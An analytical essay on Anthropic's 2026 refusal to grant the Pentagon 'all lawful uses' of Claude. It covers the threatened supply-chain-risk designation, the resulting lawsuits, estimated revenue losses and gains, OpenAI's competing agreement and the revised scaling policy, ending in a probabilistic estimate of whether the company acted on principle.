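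## Anthropic and the Pentagon: what was refused and what it cost

Three weeks after promising to keep ads out of Claude, Anthropic turned down a customer that could retaliate. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives how he would punish the company if they didn't agree. They refused two days later, knowing these threats, so outsiders know more than usual about the consequences they had in mind.

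### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was a willing military supplier before the dispute. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two resulting lawsuits, describes this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret clearance with those limits in place.

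In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. Dario Amodei and the undersecretary Emil Michael kept exchanging draft clauses, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

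At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

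### Two red lines, two reasons

The day before the deadline, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and he gave a different reason for each red line.

Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance was about rights. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly about reliability. He said that current models would put soldiers and civilians at risk, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on the problem.

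Anthropic would probably still object to surveillance if the technology improved, but it may not still object to weapons. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic's refusal on weapons is therefore evidence that it is averse to supplying unreliable ones, and it could supply reliable ones later without contradicting itself. In his private emails, Amodei had also given a practical reason for the limit on surveillance, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

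Anthropic's red lines left the military a lot of freedom. Anthropic supported partly autonomous weapons and lawful spying on foreigners. In June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the red lines. Anthropic was asking for a promise that it would have struggled to check and had no technical means of enforcing, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

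The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic refused to allow. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. This doesn't answer Amodei's complaint that some mass surveillance is legal. But it does mean that Anthropic refused to sign an agreement permitting these uses, rather than refusing to carry out a particular project.

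This affects how much aversion we can infer from Anthropic's refusal. Suppose its executives saw a 20 percent chance that the Pentagon would ever cross a red line. If they gave up a net $100 million to rule that out, and cared only about the forbidden uses, they valued avoiding those uses at $500 million or more. They may also have disliked losing any say over their product, in which case their aversion to the uses could have been much smaller. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations, while Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

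### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

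The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or through another contractor. Another order gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei another draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and OpenAI had already signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

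### What Anthropic could expect to lose

Losing the $200 million agreement was probably a small part of the expected cost. If the Pentagon had spent the money evenly, about $140 million remained in February, and at a 40 percent margin Anthropic would have kept about $56 million of that as profit. The real figure could be lower, since $200 million was a ceiling, or higher, since Anthropic expected more contracts. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court in March that Anthropic would immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard.

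Hegseth's threats also count toward the net cost of refusing, because he made them before Anthropic decided. How much they add depends on how seriously the company took them. Anthropic's executives had some reason to suspect a bluff. The government had never publicly applied the label to an American company, and Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a security risk and as essential to national security. But Hegseth had set a deadline and described the penalty to them in person.

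The table shows how much the threats could have added. The probabilities are guesses, and the revenue figures are loosely based on what executives told the court two weeks later.

| Government's response to a refusal | Chance | Revenue lost in a year | Expected loss of profit, at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends its own contracts | 40% | $150 million | $24 million |
| It also bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work | 40% | $300 million | $48 million |
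| It also frightens away many other customers | 20% | $3 billion | $240 million |

The expected loss is $312 million. It would have been $60 million if the Pentagon had been certain to end its contracts and do nothing more. Most of the $312 million comes from the last row, which is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic thought the designation would be unlawful, so its executives may have expected a court to limit the damage. If they expected a court to halve the loss in the last row, the expected loss falls to $192 million.

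The total would be much higher if they expected the loss to be permanent. The table implies an expected revenue loss of $780 million a year. Investors valued Anthropic at about 13 times its annual sales that spring, so a permanent loss of that size would have reduced the company's value by about $10 billion.

Anthropic had already refused in the autumn and in January, when it was mainly risking its business with the Pentagon. In February it refused again with far more at risk, which is evidence of a stronger aversion than the earlier refusals could show. But backing down had also become more embarrassing by then, because Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on these subjects.

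Unlike the other threats, the threat to use the Defense Production Act raised the possibility that refusing would not prevent the uses Anthropic objected to, because the government might force it to supply Claude without limits. That possibility made refusing less attractive to a principled lab, but a profit-led lab would not have minded those uses.

Some of the punishment may have been for refusing in public. Judge Lin concluded that officials were retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them, not for its position in the negotiations. The government told her that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have lost only its contracts by refusing quietly, and it was punished further for refusing openly. A lab might accept that further punishment out of principle, to warn the public, or for profit, to win admirers. On 26 February,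 however, the executives had to rely on what Hegseth had told them, and he had threatened to punish them for rejecting the clause, whether or not they did so publicly.

### Figures for a judge and figures for customers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave the court estimates of lost revenue that appear in most accounts of the dispute. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes his declaration at length. Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers took the ban to cover only their work for the Pentagon. He estimated that revenue from defence contractors and similar customers could fall by 50 to 100 percent if they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts. Allowing for how likely customers were to react that way, he wrote that Anthropic could lose "multiple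 billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about $4.6 billion.

The chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, described particular deals in his own declaration, which The Standard also summarises:

- A partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in revenue.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
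- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the situation with the Pentagon.

These deals total about $300 million, a tenth of the loss if "multiple billions" meant $3 billion. Smith was describing only the first ten days, and more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Even so, only the $300 million reflected changes that had already begun, since the "multiple billions" was a forecast of how frightened customers would behave.

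Anthropic had reason to present its losses to the court as large and permanent, because a court will normally grant an injunction before trial only if the plaintiff faces harm that a later payment could not repair. Rao's declaration fits that requirement closely. He described a spiral in which losing customers drives away investors and losing investors drives away customers, and said that the result would be "almost impossible to reverse". Lying in a declaration is a crime, so he is unlikely to have invented his figures. But an estimate of what "could" happen can be very pessimistic without being a lie.

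Anthropic was more optimistic when it addressed its customers. On 27 February, its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* told commercial customers that their access to Claude was "completely unaffected". On 5 March, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Four days later, the company warned a court that it might lose billions. These statements don't contradict each other, because the earlier ones were about what the law prohibited and the court declarations were about what customers might do out of fear. But Anthropic wanted to reassure customers and alarm the judge, so the actual harm to its business was probably somewhere between the two accounts.

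Rao also worried about investors. One had told him that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies to ask about their use of Claude. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. 1789 would have received shares in return for that money, so Anthropic lost only the difference between 1789's terms and the next investor's. It had already raised more than $60 billion from others.

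### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale is a useful check on its court filings because the company wrote it for readers with different interests. A company that omits or misstates a serious risk in its prospectus may have to compensate investors, so it has good reason to disclose the risk. But unlike a plaintiff, it gains nothing by making the damage look as bad as possible.

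Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the president's order and the designation, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It said government measures could damage its reputation among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome. It also warned that customers might delay or decide against purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

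These are the same dangers that Rao described, but the passages that Reuters quotes contain no figure for them. By October, three-quarters of the year covered by Rao's forecast had passed. If Anthropic had already lost billions of dollars in sales, it would have risked misleading investors by telling them only that it "may" lose revenue. The prospectus therefore suggests that the worst forecast had not come true, though the forecast may still have been reasonable in March, when no court had yet intervened.

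This comparison is somewhat weakened by legal caution, which leads companies to list far more risks than they expect to suffer. By Nolan's count, Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to threats to its business. The company also listed June's export restrictions among the government actions that could hurt it. Those restrictions resulted from refusing the Pentagon only if the government would not otherwise have imposed them, and a report about Fable 5's safeguards appears to have triggered them.

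### Two lawsuits with different results

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged it in two courts. In California, Lin considered the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and a designation made under a military procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

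On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that blocked the measures before her, though the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. MeriTalk explains that after the two rulings, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still sell to other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude as long as they kept it out of their Pentagon work.

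Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government could not dispute evidence that Anthropic had no access to models once the Pentagon had installed them. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic while calling it a threat, and had later discussed working with it on Mythos.

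A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the second designation. It ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

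The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Which losses materialised

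Anthropic has lost its Pentagon business, at least for now. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, part of the programme that Google gave up in 2018. Accounts differ on when the contracts ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation, but government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Either way, Anthropic can't earn new revenue from the Pentagon while the second designation stands.

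| Possible loss | Anthropic's estimate in March | Situation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year | lost while the designation stands |
| All public-sector business, including the above | more than $500 million a year | partly lost, but civilian agencies may still buy |
| Deals with financial companies and other named customers | about $200 million | disrupted, paused or cut in March; final outcome unclear |
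| Revenue from the whole business in 2026 | down by "multiple billions" | no visible fall |

Lin's injunction probably prevented much of the damage to Anthropic's civilian business. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude within days of the president's order, before the injunction. By mid-April, news outlets were reporting that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos.

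Anthropic's revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. Government lawyers cited this growth as evidence that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave the argument little weight because most of the measures were no longer in force during that period. Rapid growth can also hide a large loss. If Anthropic would otherwise have made $12 billion that quarter, it lost $400 million while still appearing to thrive. And some of the growth may have come from people who admired the refusal, in which case it counts toward the reward B and is not evidence that the penalties were small.

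The loss of government business could grow. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic's annualized public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January, and that the company had expected this business to reach several billion dollars within five years. The refusal is therefore now partly an installment cost, which Anthropic will keep paying as long as the Pentagon excludes it. Anthropic could try to end the exclusion by accepting the "all lawful uses" clause, though the government's lawyers have suggested that even this might not restore the Pentagon's trust.

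## Anthropic and the Pentagon: what the refusal earned and how it is read

Two days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. To estimate how much Anthropic stood to lose overall by refusing, we need to weigh the penalties against the rewards that its executives could have expected on 26 February 2026.

### New users

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives daily estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. American downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on 27 February and another 51 percent the next day, roughly doubling in two days. In-app subscription spending rose about 60 percent over the same period. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

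OpenAI caused some of this by announcing its own Pentagon agreement late on 27 February. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent the following day, but its daily American users fell only 2 percent compared with the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

Claude had also been climbing before the refusal. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th on 28 January. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, writes that Claude stayed in the top ten after the Super Bowl commercials, but Lee reports that it was more than 20 places below first on 22 February. If Lee is right, the effect of the commercials had mostly faded, and the dispute explains more of Claude's rise to first place.

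### How much revenue the refusal brought in

By Anthropic's own figures, its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion in May. It was already growing very fast. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by that September. Between January 2025 and February 2026, it doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, it would have reached $28 billion by late May, $19 billion less than Anthropic reported.

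The refusal probably explains very little of the extra $19 billion in revenue. Anthropic would have needed almost 80 million new subscribers, each paying $240 a year, to earn that much. Its largest source of revenue is developers and businesses that pay per token, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Annualised revenue from Claude Code, its programming tool, had risen from $1 billion in November to $2.5 billion in February, before the refusal. Some businesses may have chosen Claude because they admired Anthropic's position, but the dispute had made others wary of working with it.

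The value of the new consumers can be roughly estimated. If Claude had been getting 50,000 downloads a day and the refusal doubled that for a month, it brought in 1.5 million extra downloads. If one in twenty led to a subscription, Anthropic gained 75,000 subscribers and $18 million a year. Even ten times as many subscribers would have added only $180 million a year, or $72 million in profit at a 40 percent margin.

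The effect on hiring is harder to estimate, because there are no public figures on applications or resignations. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* mentions a video that appeared to show the words "you give us courage" chalked outside Anthropic's offices. Alex Turner later resigned from Google over its classified deal, which shows that at least some researchers care about such contracts when choosing an employer.

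### What executives could foresee

Anthropic's executives had reason to expect some public approval, because their Super Bowl campaign had just shown that people would try Claude if it looked more principled than ChatGPT. But they could hardly have foreseen the boycott of ChatGPT, since OpenAI had not yet signed and Altman had spoken in support of Anthropic's position. The 37 percent rise on 27 February is therefore a better guide to the approval they might have expected than the larger rise the next day, though President Trump's order also drew a lot of attention to Claude on the 27th.

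New subscriptions alone were unlikely to cover the expected penalties. In the previous section's example, the expected loss of profit was $312 million in the first year, or $192 million if the executives expected a court to limit the damage. Keeping staff could have been worth more than the new subscriptions. If 100 researchers would have left had Anthropic given in, and each was worth $5 million to the company, keeping them saved it $500 million, which would make refusing profitable under either estimate.

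However, if the executives thought that customers would stay away permanently, the company stood to lose about $10 billion in value, 20 times what it would have saved by keeping those researchers. Whether the net cost C was above zero therefore depends mainly on how long the executives expected the damage to last and how many staff they feared losing, and outsiders can only guess at both.

### OpenAI's agreement

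The Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). OpenAI agreed but stated red lines very similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

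The contract itself is less strict. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but used existing law to define what that meant.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced an addition that bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

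Amodei had complained about this kind of purchased data. According to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' publicly available information in bulk, and the Pentagon had refused. The Pentagon may therefore have given OpenAI something close to what it had denied Anthropic a few days earlier. But OpenAI's clause covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an agency may still be able to gather information about Americans while officially looking for something else.

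OpenAI's defence relies more on its control of the technology than on the contract's wording. The company runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters on them, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. It also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government could not gain new permissions by loosening them. Anthropic had much less technical control over the models it supplied.

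Critics doubt that these protections would work. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) warns readers not to expect proof. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* questions OpenAI's statement that it could end the contract if the government broke it. Ending a Pentagon contract over a disputed use would look very damaging after what had just happened to Anthropic.

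OpenAI's decision to sign is weak evidence that it has no scruples, because a lab could sincerely oppose these uses and still sign if it believed its filters would prevent them. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed the supply-chain risk designation. But if OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, as it claims, Anthropic might have avoided the punishment by negotiating for similar ones. In that case, Anthropic's refusal might partly reflect a wish to control its product or a reluctance to back down in public.

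### Principle, publicity or a narrow quarrel

Anthropic describes its refusal as an act of conscience. After Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Even andreisavine, who criticises the company's safety policy in the newsletter article *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, says the refusal "showed a company willing to bleed for its principles". The best evidence for this view is that the executives heard the threats before they refused. Promising never to give in carried little immediate risk, but it made giving in later more embarrassing.

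Others see Anthropic as a political opponent or a company looking for an advantage. Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company". His adviser David Sacks had accused it in October 2025 of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules favouring it over its competitors. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also recently given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The quarrel over surveillance gave that campaign useful publicity.

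The publicity made refusing less painful than it might have been, but the refusal was still a risky political strategy because it antagonised an administration that would be buying and regulating AI for almost three more years. Anthropic had also kept negotiating in private, which a company that mainly wanted a public fight would have had little reason to do.

A third group of critics thinks Anthropic refused very little. Anthropic was the first leading lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it said it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024" and intended to continue. Its partnership with Palantir made Claude part of military operations. The Internet Governance Project says the military used Claude to attack Iran on 28 February, less than 24 hours after Trump's ban. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist. If so, one of Anthropic's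 two red lines ruled out something the Pentagon could not yet do.

Amodei's remarks in June about the school strike in Minab support this reading. Amnesty International says the strike was unlawful and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. According to Amodei, even if the military had used Claude in the strike, that would not have crossed the red lines. People who object to any use of AI in choosing targets therefore have no reason to be reassured by Anthropic's refusal.

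These critics are right that the red lines cover little, but Hegseth threatened the same punishment however rarely the disputed clauses might matter. If anything, a profit-led lab would have found it easier to concede two uses that the Pentagon said it did not want. The narrowness of the refusal mainly limits what the refusal shows about Anthropic's attitude to other military work, most of which the company was happy to do.

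The Internet Governance Project praises Anthropic's stand but thinks the attention to one company's principles is misplaced. It argues that safeguards "cannot rely on corporate goodwill alone", because a competitor can immediately undercut a company that refuses. It wants laws that reward companies for keeping meaningful safeguards and protect them from retaliation.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours, Google signed in April, and the Pentagon eventually replaced Claude. Anthropic may have been completely sincere and still had little effect on what the military can do with AI. For a legislator, other suppliers' acceptance of the Pentagon's terms probably matters more than anything the refusal reveals about Anthropic.

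### The promise Anthropic dropped

On 24 February, the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks. It had described earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Those versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, but the new one does not. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* says the two stories together "arguably paint a chilling picture".

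Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) sets out the company's central argument that if one careful lab pauses while the others continue, it falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models, and less responsible developers take the lead.

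In place of the old promise, Anthropic said it would publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it called nonbinding. It kept its existing safeguards.

The Pentagon's ultimatum probably didn't cause the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A source told KRDO that the two were "separate and unrelated". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

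Williams and Freund were initially critical because they worried that Anthropic would become more likely to release dangerous models, that other companies would weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would mostly be judging its own progress. They also argued that if no lab can realistically pause alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. But on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

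In the refusal model, dropping the pledge shows only that Anthropic's aversion to catastrophic risk is below some very high limit. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and that meeting the old standards might then require a years-long pause. Such a pause could have destroyed most of a business with sales of $14 billion a year. A principled lab might also have dropped the pledge if it believed that pausing on its own would make the world less safe.

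The change is stronger evidence about how far to rely on Anthropic's promises. The pledge was meant to bind the company, but Anthropic withdrew it before having to pause, and the immediate consequences were bad press and some lost trust. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Nothing obviously stronger binds Anthropic to its red lines, although it has kept them under much greater pressure.

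A sceptic could reasonably suspect that Anthropic kept the promise the public was watching and dropped the one that might have harmed it most, as a profit-led lab would. But a lab concerned only with its image would probably not have announced the change during a public dispute about its principles.

### Who could give up the red lines

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its new shareholders can't force it to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says a company set up by the seven founders controls 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in Anthropic.

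According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This structure reduces the risk that investors will change Anthropic's values, but it doesn't prevent the founders from changing their minds. Whether the red lines last therefore depends more on the founders, the staff and the trustees than on the other shareholders.

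*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held at the same time. With that much money, Anthropic could give up a $200 million contract more easily than it could in February, so refusing the same contract again would be weaker evidence of its values unless the threatened penalties had grown too.

### From 30 percent to what?

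As before, suppose an observer thought there was a 30 percent chance that Anthropic was principled. How much the refusal should change that estimate depends on how much the executives expected to lose by refusing. The table compares generous, sceptical and intermediate assumptions.

| | Generous | Compromise | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that refusing looked profitable | 15% | 30% | 50% |
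| Chance that it looked costly, but a principled lab would pay | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Chance that it looked too costly even for a principled lab | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Belief after the refusal | 68% | 52% | 41% |
| Belief after the pause pledge is also taken into account | 60% | 43% | 33% |

A profit-led lab refuses only in the situation in the first row, while a principled lab refuses in the first two. The generous case assumes that the executives believed Hegseth's threats, expected lasting damage to the business, and did not expect many staff to leave if they gave in. In that case, a profit-led lab refuses 15 percent of the time and a principled lab 75 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. In the sceptical case, the executives thought Hegseth was bluffing or that a court would soon stop him, and they expected to lose important researchers and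 a lot of goodwill by backing down.

The best available check on the first row is the other three labs, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all accepted similar terms. That none of them refused suggests that profit-led labs rarely do, but three is a tiny sample. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary refusal and one imaginary acceptance, which gives a refusal rate of one in five. Just Security similarly notes that defence contracts tend to be large and stable and to bring political goodwill, so taking the work that Anthropic declined would seem commercially rational.

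One in five is probably too low for Anthropic. Its executives had already publicly committed to the red lines, and it may have attracted more staff who would resign over them. Its competitors also faced different choices. Google, for example, signed after seeing how the government punished a refusal. The compromise is therefore 30 percent, which leaves the observer 52 percent confident that Anthropic would give up money to avoid the uses it refused.

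The last row is for an observer judging Anthropic's restraint more generally. It assumes a 60 percent chance that a principled lab would have dropped the pause pledge, and an 85 percent chance that a profit-led lab would have. On the sceptical assumptions, the refusal and the dropped pledge together leave the observer almost back at 30 percent.

Most of the disagreement comes from the first row. An internal forecast from February 2026 of lost sales or likely resignations would do more to settle it than any download or revenue figures from after the refusal.
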